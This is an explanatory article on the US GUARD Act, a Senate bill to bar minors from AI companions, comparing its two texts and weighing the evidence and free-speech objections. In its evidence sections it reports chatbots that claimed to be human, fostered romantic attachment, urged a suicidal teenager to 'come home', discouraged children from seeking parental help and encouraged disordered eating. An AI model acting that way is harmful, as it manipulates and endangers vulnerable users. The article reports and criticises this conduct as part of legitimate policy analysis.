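# The GUARD Act: the US Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors

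## What the bill would require

The GUARD Act (S. 3062) is a US Senate bill that would bar people under 18 from using AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate a relationship with the user. It would also require companies to check the ages of companion users, make all chatbots disclose that they are machines, and create two federal crimes for companies whose chatbots engage minors sexually or push them towards self-harm. The name stands for "Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue". Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the bill on 28 October 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and four other senators. Parents who blame chatbots for their children's deaths or injuries attended the press conference. The Senate Judiciary Committee rewrote the bill and approved the new text unanimously on 30 April 2026. Hawley had nineteen cosponsors from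 both parties when the committee sent the bill to the full Senate on 11 May.

Chatbots date back to ELIZA, released in 1966, which imitated a psychotherapist by matching keywords to scripted replies. Many phone trees and customer-service tools still work that way. Modern chatbots run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and write a new answer each time. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a briefing from Congress's non-partisan research staff, distinguishes two kinds by purpose. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude handle many tasks, from searching for information to writing code. Developers design companion chatbots to foster a personal, ongoing relationship in which the software acts as a friend, mentor, romantic partner or fictional character. Character.AI, which offers customisable characters, had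 over 20 million monthly users in 2025. In 2022, about half the users of Replika, another companion app, had a romantic relationship with the chatbot.

People use both general assistants and AI companions for company. General assistants converse in a human tone, can recall earlier conversations, and often don't avoid intimate subjects. A 2026 Pew survey cited by the Congressional Research Service found that one in ten American adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and one in 25 for companionship. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a children's media group, 12% of teenagers had used AI companions for emotional or mental health support, though that figure may include general assistants. A law aimed at companions therefore needs a test to distinguish them from general assistants. The obvious options are what the company designed the product to do and how the product behaves,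 and Hawley's bill has used each in turn.

### Two texts under one number

A Senate committee can only recommend changes to a bill, which take effect in the text only if the full Senate agrees to them. To recommend many changes at once, a committee usually adopts an "amendment in the nature of a substitute" at a meeting called a markup, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee Markup Process in the Senate* (2024). The substitute strikes out everything after the bill's opening formula and inserts new language, which may differ from the old by a few technical edits or have nothing in common with it. If the Senate takes up the bill, the substitute automatically comes before it as well.

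S. 3062 therefore has two texts. Hawley filed the introduced version, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), in October 2025. The committee replaced it with the reported version, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), which follows a draft Hawley wrote for the markup, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026). The official print of May 2026 contains both versions, with the old text struck out and the new text after it.

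Press accounts often confuse the introduced and amended versions of the bill. Roll Call, a news outlet that covers Congress, reported that the committee released the amendment only after the markup, which may be part of the reason. After the vote, K-12 Dive, an education news site, described the bill as requiring age checks for all chatbot users and setting fines of up to $100,000, but both details come from the introduced version.

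| Provision | Introduced version (October 2025) | Reported version (April–May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who owns, operates or otherwise makes available a chatbot to people in the US | Anyone who makes a chatbot publicly available to end consumers |
| Mandatory accounts and age checks | All AI chatbots | AI companions only |
| Test for an AI companion | Mainly the purpose of the design | Behaviour towards the user |
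| "Not human" notice | Start of each conversation and every 30 minutes | Start of each conversation |
| "No professional services" notice | Start and regular intervals | Start and regular intervals |
| Sexual-content offence | Chatbot "poses a risk" of soliciting minors | Chatbot actually engages minors or shows them erotic material |
| Self-harm and violence offence | Users of any age | Minors only |
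| Maximum fine, criminal or civil | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Subpoena power for the Attorney General | Yes | No |

### What counts as an AI companion

Both versions define a companion as a type of "artificial intelligence chatbot". The reported version defines this as any interactive computer service or software application that generates responses that are "not fully predetermined", accepts open-ended input and adapts its output to that input or its context. The introduced version used almost the same definition but also referred to "new expressive content". Purely scripted programs like ELIZA fall outside both definitions.

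The bill also excludes a narrow tool from its definition of a chatbot if the tool's responses are limited to "contextualized replies" and it cannot respond on topics outside a specified purpose. An airline's booking assistant that will also discuss football fails the second condition, so it counts as a chatbot.

The introduced version defined an AI companion as a chatbot that also met two conditions. It had to provide "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs", which nearly every modern chatbot does, and it had to be "designed to encourage or facilitate" the simulation of friendship, companionship, "therapeutic communication" or, more broadly, interpersonal or emotional interaction. "Facilitate" sets a low bar, because a company that builds a general assistant to hold a warm conversation has arguably designed it to facilitate emotional interaction, however it advertises the product.

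The reported version drops the question of design. A chatbot is a companion if it "simulates a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" with the user and does so in at least one of these ways:

- it exhibits persistent responses that suggest affection or attachment towards the user;
- it engages in interactions that involve emotional disclosures from the user;
- it presents at least one persistent identity, persona or character, and also holds itself out as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

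A Character.AI character clearly fits the last description. Emotional disclosure is the loosest of the three, because it depends partly on what the user chooses to confide. Someone who tells a general assistant about a divorce has made an emotional disclosure, so whether the assistant counts as an AI companion then depends on the opening condition, which is ambiguous. "Sustained" plainly modifies "interpersonal relationship", but it may not also modify "emotional interaction", in which case a single sympathetic exchange might be enough. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes the bill, thinks even an empathetic customer-service chatbot could qualify.

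Neither version exempts mental-health tools by name. The reported version no longer mentions "therapeutic communication", but it could still cover therapy chatbots because they invite emotional disclosures. A chatbot that only leads users through scripted exercises might qualify for the narrow-purpose exception. A related House bill, H.R. 8623, defines AI companion differently from both versions.

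The definition of "covered entity", the company or person with duties under the bill, also narrowed. The introduced version covered anyone who owned or operated a chatbot available to people in the United States. The reported version covers anyone who makes one "publicly available to end consumers". That seems to exclude a company's internal tools, and probably a developer that only supplies a model to other businesses.

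### Accounts, age checks and the lockout

The committee's biggest change was to narrow who has to prove their age. The introduced version would have required everyone to have an account to use any AI chatbot, and required companies to verify every account holder's age. An adult who wanted a recipe from a general assistant would have needed to show identification or pass some other check. The reported version applies both requirements only to AI companions, although a general assistant that met the definition of an AI companion would take on the full set of duties.

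Under the reported version, a company that offers AI companions would have to freeze every existing account on the day the law takes effect and restore an account only after verifying that the user is an adult. New users would go through the same check when they sign up. The company would also have to classify each user as a minor or an adult and "periodically re-verify" accounts that have already passed, though neither version says how often.

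The introduced version called for "age data", which the company would use to sort users. The reported version instead calls for verification that the user is an adult, so anyone who cannot or will not provide it, including an adult, would be denied access.

A typed birth date or a ticked box is not enough in either version. Nor may a company infer that someone is an adult because they share an internet address or device with one. Beyond that, the introduced version named only government-issued identification and left the rest to "any other commercially reasonable method" that was reliable and accurate. It also required each user to pass every check that the company employed. The reported version drops that rule, asks for "reasonable certainty", and lists more kinds of proof:

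- a government-issued identification, or another form of identification that authentic documents corroborate;
- age information from an account at a financial institution, such as a credit card;
- age information from the user's account for a phone's or computer's operating system;
- age information from an app-store account;
- any other commercially reasonable method that can determine whether the user is an adult.

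The financial, operating-system and app-store routes count only if their age information comes from verified identification. A user might therefore avoid giving the chatbot company a document, but only if they had already given one to a bank, Apple or Google. The last item could perhaps allow methods that need no document, such as estimating age from a face scan, though neither version mentions them.

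Companies may hire outside firms to run the checks but remain liable for the result. The reported version forbids contracts with vendors based in, or closely affiliated with, a "covered nation", which defence procurement law defines as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also extends the data rules to vendors. Those rules limit collection to what is minimally necessary, require protection against unauthorised access and industry-standard encryption in transit, and forbid sharing, transferring or selling the data to "any other entity". It is unclear how a company could use a vendor without transferring data to it; presumably the vendor would collect the data directly. The bill sets no fixed deadline for deletion. Companies may keep the data as long as reasonably necessary to verify a user's status or "maintain compliance with this Act", which could be a long time because compliance includes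 repeat checks.

If the process determines that a user is a minor, the company must block that user from every AI companion it offers. This ban is nearly identical in the two versions, and neither allows a parent to approve an account, even for a 17-year-old. EFF gives the example of a parent on military deployment who wants to set up an AI storyteller for a young child.

The bill places the duty only on the company, with no penalty for a teenager who gets round the age check or a parent who helps. The ban covers users whom the process "determines" to be minors, so a company that ran a reasonable check and mistook a 16-year-old for an adult would not obviously have broken it.

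### Disclosures

In both versions of the bill, the disclosure rules cover all AI chatbots and users of every age. At the start of each conversation, a chatbot must disclose "clearly and conspicuously" that it is an AI system and not a human. Developers must also program it not to claim to be human and not to answer deceptively when a user asks. This rule would apply even to an adult's role-play companion whose character is a person.

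The introduced version required chatbots to repeat the "not human" notice every 30 minutes. The reported version drops the repetition but still requires a chatbot to tell the user, at the start of each conversation and "at reasonably regular intervals", that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services and that the user should consult a licensed professional for such advice. The chatbot may not present itself, directly or indirectly, as a therapist, physician, lawyer or other licensed professional.

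A person who talks to a companion all evening would be reminded repeatedly that it is not a lawyer but only once that it is not human. The notice about professional services would appear whatever the subject, so a student asking for help with algebra would see it too.

### The two criminal offences

Both versions would add a chapter on artificial intelligence to Title 18 of the US Code, the main federal criminal statute. The chapter's two offences would apply to all AI chatbots. Makers of general assistants could therefore be prosecuted under the reported version, even though it would not require them to carry out the age checks.

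For each offence, the accused must act "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact that" the chatbot is of the forbidden kind. Reckless disregard means ignoring a known or obvious risk, so a company would not be guilty because of a malfunction that nobody could have foreseen.

In the introduced version, the first offence was to design, develop or make available a chatbot that "poses a risk of soliciting, encouraging, or inducing minors" to engage in, describe or simulate sexually explicit conduct, or to create or transmit images of such conduct. The chatbot did not have to have solicited anyone. A careful developer that tested its model and measured a small remaining risk would then know of the risk, and would arguably commit the offence by releasing the product. Senator Hawley's office, in *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*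 (2025), described the offence more narrowly, as a crime for companies that "knowingly" offer minors AI companions of this kind, but the text covered all chatbots and included recklessness.

The reported version drops "design" and "develop" and applies only to making a chatbot publicly available. The company must now know or recklessly disregard that the chatbot actually engages in the prohibited conduct, and the mere possibility that it might is no longer enough. The offence covers a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or obscene material, or erotically describes or simulates it to them. It also covers one that makes available to a minor material that erotically depicts, describes or simulates certain sexual images, including obscene images of child abuse. Because recklessness means ignoring a risk, a company that disregarded a stream of complaints could still be guilty.

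Roll Call described this as a softening, and on the whole it is, but the offence now also covers different conduct. The introduced version concerned what a chatbot might lead a minor to do, expressly including making and sending sexual images, while the reported version concerns what the chatbot does with the minor or shows to the minor. The old wording clearly covered a chatbot that asked a 14-year-old for nude photographs. Under the new wording, prosecutors might have to argue that the request itself "engages" the minor in sexually explicit conduct.

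The second offence concerns self-harm and violence. The introduced version covered a chatbot that "encourages, promotes, or coerces" self-harm, including suicide, or imminent violence, whether physical or sexual, and did not mention the user's age. The reported version covers one that "solicits, induces, or coerces minors" to commit suicide or to carry out self-injury, imminent unlawful violence or homicide. This adds homicide but otherwise makes the offence much narrower. A company whose chatbot talked an adult into suicide would commit no crime under it. The verbs are also narrower, since a chatbot can promote self-harm in general terms without soliciting anybody to do it. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which supports the bill, missed this narrowing in *Victory! The GUARD Act Advances Out of Committee*, which still described the crime as covering chatbots that "promote or coerce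 suicide".

Either offence is punishable by a fine but not by prison. The maximum fine rose from $100,000 per offence in the introduced version to $250,000 in the reported one. Neither version specifies how to count offences. Because the bill forbids making the chatbot available, a court might count one offence per product or one per minor. For a large company, the total fine depends far more on that count than on the maximum per offence.

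### Enforcement and start date

Breaches of the rules on accounts, age checks, disclosures and the companion ban would be civil matters. The US Attorney General could sue in federal court for an order to stop the violation, for restitution, and for civil penalties. The reported version of the bill raises the maximum penalty per violation from $100,000 to $250,000. It also removes the Attorney General's power, included in the introduced version, to issue subpoenas and compel testimony while investigating. Federal lawyers would therefore have to rely on their general powers and on evidence obtained after suing.

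State attorneys general could also sue on behalf of their residents, but only for injunctions. EFF overstates the states' role in both versions when it describes fines "enforced by both federal and state officials". The reported version allows state suits only for violations of the civil rules, whereas the introduced version allowed them for any violation of the Act. Neither version gives users or their families a right to sue under the Act.

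The Attorney General may write regulations, within limits added by the committee. They may not impose requirements that the Act does not expressly authorise, or address the development, deployment or general operation of AI systems beyond the Act's own obligations and offences. A future Attorney General could probably specify what "reasonably regular intervals" means for the notice about professional services, but would find it much harder to justify restoring the half-hourly "not human" notice by regulation.

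Two passages seem written with a constitutional challenge in mind. The findings at the start of both versions call the protection of children "a compelling governmental interest", the standard courts apply to many laws restricting speech. The reported version adds a severability clause, which would keep the rest of the Act in force if a court struck down one part.

The bill would leave in place state laws that are "at least as protective" of chatbot users. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from ITIF, a technology-policy think tank that opposes the ban, objects that the amended bill would not preempt (override) state legislation and so would leave companies with a patchwork of state rules. The objection is correct for stricter state laws, though the introduced version of the bill had the same clause. The clause does not protect weaker state laws,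 and courts would have to decide whether they conflicted with the federal rules.

Both versions would take effect 180 days after enactment, with no phase-in for small companies. Neither would require the Attorney General to issue regulations, so companies could have to freeze every companion account on that date without official guidance on which of their products count as companions.

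## The case for a ban and the evidence of harm

Hawley built much of the case for the bill at a hearing he chaired on 16 September 2025, six weeks before he introduced it. Three parents, a psychologist and a child-safety advocate testified to the crime subcommittee, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). Hawley had invited Meta and other companies, but none sent a witness. Two days later he demanded communications about chatbot policies from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, as his office announced in *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025).

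### The argument for keeping minors out

Supporters of a ban argue that companies design AI companions to win users' attachment because attached users stay longer. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after months of using Character.AI. She testified that the company gave its chatbots human mannerisms and designed them to mirror and validate children's emotions. According to her lawsuit, characters stuttered to convey nervousness, wrote "Uhm", displayed the dots that mean someone is typing, and often insisted that they were real people.

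Supporters of a ban argue that adolescents are poorly equipped to resist AI companions. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association told the subcommittee that puberty makes young people hypersensitive to social feedback while they still struggle to limit their time online. A chatbot that agrees with almost everything gives teenagers endless approval and spares them the small conflicts through which people learn empathy and compromise. Prinstein said that the quality of adolescent relationships helps predict health, salary and mortality 40 years later, and that time with a chatbot replaces time with other people.

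Hawley's explanation for why companies allow this was "in one word, profit". He displayed leaked Meta guidelines under which it was "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The guidelines are some of the supporters' best evidence because they record a company's policy, not a malfunction. Meta later said it would revise them. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican who cosponsors the bill, called such conversations "sick and twisted", according to the Alabama Political Reporter's *Sen. Britt discusses dangers of AI chatbots in Senate Judiciary Subcommittee* (2025).

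Character.AI's losses complicate the talk of profit. The company was losing $8–9 million a month as of August 2026 and filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays press reports of the chief executive's court declaration. Revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month, while computing alone cost $10 million a month in 2025. The company partly blamed its legal costs, but Koebler (2026) reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that its business was unsustainable even without them. But a company that loses money can still have a strong motive to hold users' attention. In August 2024, Character.AI announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed its technology and rehired its founders.

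Finally, supporters argue that weaker measures have failed. A Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe had set screen-time limits and parental controls, and her son had no social media accounts. He still began using Character.AI, which was then rated for ages 12 and over. Blumenthal compared the product to a car with defective brakes and said companies were blaming parents for the crash. On the morning of the hearing, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published new promises about teenagers' safety, which Hawley dismissed. When the committee approved the bill the following April, Blumenthal said he was "done with 'trust us'", according to *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*, from his office.

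Senator Hawley's office presented the age limit as a "bright-line" rule. Such a rule is attractive because nobody has to judge, message by message, when a conversation has become harmful. An attachment can grow over months of messages that would each look innocent to a moderator, and parents may find out too late. Doe's son began to harm himself about six months before she discovered his chats.

### What the families' cases establish

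Garcia's lawsuit is the best documented of the cases behind the bill. The *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida sets out her allegations, which Judge Anne Conway had to treat as true because she was deciding only whether the suit could go ahead. Setzer downloaded Character.AI in April 2023 and, Garcia alleged, became addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone, quit his school basketball team and did worse in class. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. Setzer died in February 2024, and Garcia alleged that the app caused his death.

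The chat excerpts in the order are more direct evidence. A character based on a *Game of Thrones* queen told Setzer that it loved him and asked him not to entertain other women's romantic or sexual interest. Another engaged him in sexual role-play. In the last exchange, he asked what would happen if he could "come home" at once, and the character urged him to do so. The quoted lines do not mention death, so the software may simply have been continuing a love story, but the bill's supporters object to putting a suicidal child in such a story at all. Garcia told senators that the platform should have responded to Setzer's suicidal thoughts by sending him to a human for help.

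In May 2025, Conway let most of the claims proceed. She held that the app was a product for the purposes of claims about defects in its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, and that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty to reduce foreseeable risks. She did not decide whether the chatbot's output was protected speech or whether the app caused Setzer's death.

No jury considered the question. In January 2026, Garcia reached a settlement in principle with Character.AI, its two founders and Google. The agreement also covered suits in Colorado, New York and Texas (AFP, *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*, 2026). The Colorado suit concerned a 13-year-old girl. Garcia permanently dropped her case on 15 October 2026, and the terms do not appear in the docket, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records published by an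 app maker. Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial, so the agreements do not confirm the allegations.

Moen found that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or injury. Florida and at least six other states had sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law, but no judge had ruled on those claims.

Doe testified that within months of downloading Character.AI, her son developed panic attacks and paranoia, stopped eating and began to harm himself. Hawley displayed screenshots of messages in which a chatbot introduced the idea of self-harm, told the boy it loved him, and discouraged him from going to his parents for help. Doe said the self-harm began at the same time as those messages. When she testified, her son had been in a mental health facility for six months.

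Matthew Raine's case involves a different kind of product, the general assistant ChatGPT. His 16-year-old son Adam, who had first used it for homework, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with it. Raine told the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. When Adam considered letting his family see that he was in danger, it told him not to. Senator Amy Klobuchar noted that, according to Raine's written testimony, ChatGPT had also referred Adam to a suicide hotline several times.

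The hotline messages support the claim that warnings alone are not enough. But the Raine case is weaker evidence for a ban on AI companions, because ChatGPT may not count as one under the reported version of the bill. That version's self-harm offence would apply to ChatGPT either way.

Cases like these don't prove that chatbots raise the risk of suicide. Millions of teenagers use chatbots, so some of those who die by suicide will have used one even if chatbots have no effect. Teenagers may also seek out companions because they are already lonely or depressed. The logs partly address this problem because they show software discouraging children from seeking help, which would be wrong whatever else was happening in a child's life. But they can't show how common such conversations are, or how the same child would have fared without the app.

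### Surveys and safety tests

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told the hearing that three in four teenagers had used AI companions, according to the group's nationally representative polling. This was the hearing's most quoted statistic, and it presumably includes teenagers who tried a companion only once.

Politicians have since overstated this finding. In the release launching the bill, Hawley said that over 70% of American children "are now using these AI products". Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, went further, saying that nearly 70% of teenagers were turning to chatbots "as a substitute for friendship". Common Sense Media's 12% figure for emotional or mental health support is a better guide, though such support is not quite the same as friendship.

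Torney also said that only 37% of parents know their children are using AI. Britt cited this alongside the figure for AI companions as if both described the same activity, but a parent could easily know about a homework assistant and not about a companion, or the reverse. Neither number measures harm, but together they show that a small risk per user could affect many children and that parents can't be relied on to notice.

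The safety tests bear more directly on the bill. Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine tested chatbots together, and Torney ranked Meta AI and Character.AI among the worst. Researchers posing as 14-year-olds described eating disorders or suicidal thoughts to Meta AI, the assistant in Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. Meta AI encouraged the disordered eating and recommended weight-loss influencers. In one conversation it proposed a joint suicide. Even when the testers clearly referred to suicide, only about one conversation in five led to appropriate help. Meta AI also brought up suicide plans and disordered eating unprompted in later conversations. Torney said The Washington Post had independently verified many of the findings.

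Meta has dismissed evidence of this type before. When The Wall Street Journal reported sexual conversations between Meta's chatbots and minors, a spokesman called the use it described "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". Testers deliberately look for failures, so their results can't show how often ordinary teenagers encounter them. Meta's objection is less persuasive for tests involving suicide, because a teenager in crisis might well write what the testers wrote. In that case, failing to offer help in four out of five conversations is a serious defect, even if such conversations are rare.

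The results also describe the chatbots of 2025, and companies update their models often. Independent researchers would need to repeat the tests to see whether safety has improved. In his written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media* (2025), Torney said that companies' terms of service create legal uncertainty for such testing.

### Loneliness, dependence and possible benefits

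Long-term effects are harder to establish than bad replies. When Britt asked what happens to people who miss out on adolescent relationships, Prinstein answered that "we need desperately more research" on the long-term effects of AI, which was still too new. The 40-year findings he cited concern relationships between people, so they imply harm from chatbots only if companions displace friends. A teenager who would otherwise have spent the evening alone may not lose anything important by talking to a chatbot.

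A survey that found more loneliness among companion users would not show that companions cause it, since loneliness might just as easily lead teenagers to use companions. Researchers would learn more by following the same teenagers over time, and more still by assigning some at random to go without companions. Such a trial would have to last long enough for attachment to develop, because the families describe changes over months, which a brief experiment could miss.

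On 29 October 2025, the day after Hawley introduced the bill, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. This gave researchers a chance to study the effects of AI companions on teenagers by comparing those who lost access with similar teenagers who had never used the app. They would need to track where the former users went, because those who moved to another chatbot would reveal little about life without one.

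The restriction shows that a leading companion company could exclude minors without a federal law. But it came after several lawsuits and under pressure from regulators, so it does not prove that companies act unprompted. A company's policy also does not bind the app's next owner. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it was seeking a buyer and would close the platform if no workable bid emerged.

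Opponents of the ban argue that it would also take away something useful. ITIF says companions can serve minors as therapists, personalised tutors or coaches, available on demand and with less pressure than a conversation in person. It says young people use them for advice, to practise social skills or for fun, and that most treat them as tools and do not confuse them with friends. ITIF cites no study or figures for these benefits. The benefits are plausible, particularly for a shy teenager rehearsing a difficult conversation, but they need the same kind of evidence as the claims of harm.

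A ban would also threaten some benefits more than others. A tutor that explains algebra doesn't need to simulate a relationship, so the reported version would leave many tutoring tools available to minors. A chatbot that offers emotional support is much more likely to count as a companion, and this use worries the expert witnesses most. Prinstein said chatbots cannot substitute for treatment by a licensed professional, and Torney said his group's tests showed that they could not reliably discuss mental health. But many teenagers have no therapist. For them the relevant comparison may be with a friend, a website or nobody at all, and evidence that a chatbot performs poorly against a professional doesn't show whether it is better than those alternatives.

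### Excluding minors or banning conduct

The witnesses in September 2025 agreed that Congress should act but asked for different things. Garcia wanted age verification to keep everyone under 18 off chatbots in general, which goes further than either version of the bill. Torney asked for "no AI companions for minors". Doe wanted safety testing and third-party certification before release. Prinstein asked for frequent reminders that AI is not human, a ban on chatbots posing as therapists, limits on the use and sale of children's data, and clear liability for harm, but he did not ask senators to exclude all minors.

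Raine questioned whether young people needed AI companionship at all, but he also saw a limit to any age-based rule, because he would not want a chatbot to treat a 20-year-old the way ChatGPT had treated Adam. He argued that companies could fix the problem if they chose to, since ChatGPT already refused to discuss some politically sensitive topics. Blumenthal's comparison with defective brakes also depends on safer designs being possible.

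If they are, Congress could require them and punish companies that don't comply. The chat logs and safety tests directly support that approach because they record specific acts, such as sexual role-play with a child or discouraging a suicidal teenager from seeking help. A rule against those acts would still let a 17-year-old use a companion for language practice or a fantasy story.

Banning AI companions for all minors requires a further premise. One possibility is that attachment to a chatbot harms adolescents even when every message is innocuous. Prinstein's account of adolescent development gives a reason to suspect this but does not demonstrate it. The other is that companies cannot or will not control what their chatbots do, so only a ban will protect children. The leaked Meta guidelines and the test results support this second premise more strongly, at least for the products of 2025.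 Better products could make it false, but the bill's age limit has no exception for a companion that proves safe.

Much of the disagreement is about who should bear the risk of being wrong until long-term studies are done. Supporters can argue that Congress should not wait for those studies while children are at risk, and that a company should have to show its product is safe before offering it to a 13-year-old. Opponents can answer that this reverses the usual burden of proof for a product that millions of teenagers already use, most of them without any known injury.

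## The objections on free speech, privacy and breadth

Many of the bill's critics accept that chatbots have harmed some children. They object that the bill restricts harmless products along with dangerous ones, limits constitutionally protected speech, and makes adults prove who they are. Most of them wrote before the committee narrowed the bill on 30 April 2026, and a few kept describing the old text afterwards, so some of their points no longer apply.

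### Breadth

The most sweeping complaints concern the bill as introduced. Just before the markup, EFF warned that it could bar teenagers from using an algebra helper or a shop's customer-service chat. EFF argued that an AI tutor that says "good question" could count as facilitating interpersonal interaction. NetChoice (2026), a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, told the committee that customers of a fast-food restaurant or an airline would have to hand over personal information because the website had a chat feature. Under the introduced version, that was plausible for any help bot whose functions were too broad for the narrow-purpose exception.

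Hawley calls the bill a "targeted, tailored effort", according to Roll Call, and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation points out that chatbots other than companions would not have to turn minors away. The committee made the argument that the bill is narrow much stronger by limiting the account and age-check requirements to companions. But the argument still depends on which products count as companions under the definition in the version the committee reported.

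| Product | Chatbot under the bill? | Simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction? | Has a listed feature? | Companion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI persona playing a boyfriend | Yes | Yes | Yes: affection, fictional character | Yes |
| General assistant to which a teenager confides grief | Yes | Unclear | Yes: emotional disclosures | Unclear |
| Homework tutor with a named character | Yes, unless it cannot leave a narrow subject | Not if it only teaches | Probably: persistent fictional character | Probably not |
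| Shop's help bot | Not if it can discuss only the shop's business | Doubtful | Perhaps: an upset customer's complaint | Almost certainly not |
| Video-game character | Only if it takes open-ended input and its lines are not all scripted | Depends on its role in the game | Yes: fictional character | Yes, if it befriends the player |

General assistants are the hardest to classify, because a single sympathetic reply to a grieving teenager might or might not count as simulating emotional interaction. A month of nightly conversations with an assistant that remembers them would look more like a relationship. A company must check the age of a companion's users at sign-up, before it knows what they will confide. It would therefore have to classify the assistant in advance by how it tends to behave, but the definition doesn't specify how often a chatbot must act like a companion to count as one.

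An AI tutor called Professor Owl has a persistent character, but it does not simulate a relationship by explaining algebra. If it also asks about a student's day and says it missed her, it starts to look like a companion. The developer can cut the small talk, though some children may work harder for a friendly owl. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, voted for the bill and immediately asked for revisions, citing the results of Alpha School in Texas with AI (Medill News Service, 2026). The reported version would affect such a school only if its software behaved like a companion.

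EFF's concern about empathetic customer-service bots relies on the phrase about emotional disclosures and gives little weight to the opening condition, which requires a simulated emotional interaction. "I'm sorry your parcel is late" is weak evidence of one, and the shop can remove the doubt by restricting the bot to orders and returns.

The bill does not exempt games. A blacksmith with scripted lines is not a chatbot, and one that runs on a language model but can talk only about swords may qualify for the narrow-purpose exception. But a language-model character who travels with the player, jokes, shares secrets and falls in love over the course of the game probably meets every part of the definition of an AI companion. The studio would then have to keep minors away from that character, even in a game rated for teenagers.

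Companies that make general assistants rather than companions would still be subject to the two criminal offences. The self-harm offence gives them little reason to check ages, because they can train an assistant not to urge anyone towards suicide, and adults lose nothing of value. But erotic writing is generally lawful for adults, and some will pay for it. A company that wants to sell it would need to keep minors out, though it could avoid age checks by refusing all such requests. The offences would therefore push some companies towards age checks and others towards stricter content rules for everyone.

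The civil penalties may put more pressure on companies than the criminal ones, because they apply even when a company did not act knowingly or recklessly. A company that honestly but wrongly decided that its assistant was not a companion could owe up to $250,000 per violation. EFF predicts that companies facing this risk will block minors or remove conversational features. That seems likely for assistants that come close to the definition of a companion, and removing features would affect adults too.

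### Free speech

The First Amendment bars Congress from "abridging the freedom of speech", and how strictly courts review a law depends on how it affects speech. A law that singles out speech for its subject or message normally faces strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and few laws pass this test. A law that burdens speech only incidentally, or regulates its time, place or manner, faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a reasonably close fit between the law and that interest. A law that doesn't restrict speech at all usually needs only a rational basis.

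Opponents first have to show that a chatbot's output is speech. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, agrees that a machine has no rights but argues that the Constitution protects the output because developers express themselves when they design a chatbot and users do so when they prompt it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, told Medill News Service that AI companies have "a more diluted" speech interest than social media companies and that the government has a strong chance of winning.

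*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida case over Sewell Setzer's death, gives Thayer some support. In May 2025, Judge Conway declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. But she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. FIRE wanted a prompt appeal, warning that early rulings on new technologies can remain the default for decades. The families settled before an appeals court considered the question, so other judges can disagree with her.

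If the output is speech, minors have a right to receive most of it. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology-law think tank, argued against the introduced version in Techdirt's *Don't Ban Kids From Using Chatbots*. Teenagers use chatbots for schoolwork, news and entertainment, and the government can withhold only narrow categories of speech from them, such as material that is obscene for minors. Jung argued that a ban triggered by "friendship" or "therapeutic communication" depends on content and so faces strict scrutiny. He thought the ban would fail that test because Congress could instead require parental controls or safeguards against sexual conversations. He wrote as though the bill barred minors from chatbots in general, which neither version does, but his argument also applies to a ban on companions. ITIF likewise thinks the reported version is not content-neutral.

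Supporters could answer that the bill regulates a product that simulates relationships, whatever opinions it expresses. In August 2026 a federal judge refused to block a California law on addictive feeds, holding that personalised feeds for minors are a "mirror" of users' own interests and not speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). This ruling helps supporters a little, but a feed mainly selects and ranks posts, while a companion writes sentences. The committee may also have weakened the supporters' defence by replacing a test of the chatbot's design with a test of its behaviour, because a court has to read a chatbot's responses to decide whether they suggest affection.

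Two Supreme Court decisions point in different directions. *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) is the opponents' best precedent. The Court applied strict scrutiny and struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. It required proof that the games directly caused harm to children, and studies showing a correlation were not enough. The Court also rejected the argument that games deserve less protection because players take part in them, so it would be harder to defend the bill on the grounds that companions are interactive. The evidence that companions harm minors in general does not yet meet *Brown*'s standard, although the chat logs are more direct evidence than anything California had. California's law also let parents buy the games for their children, while the GUARD Act gives parents no such option.

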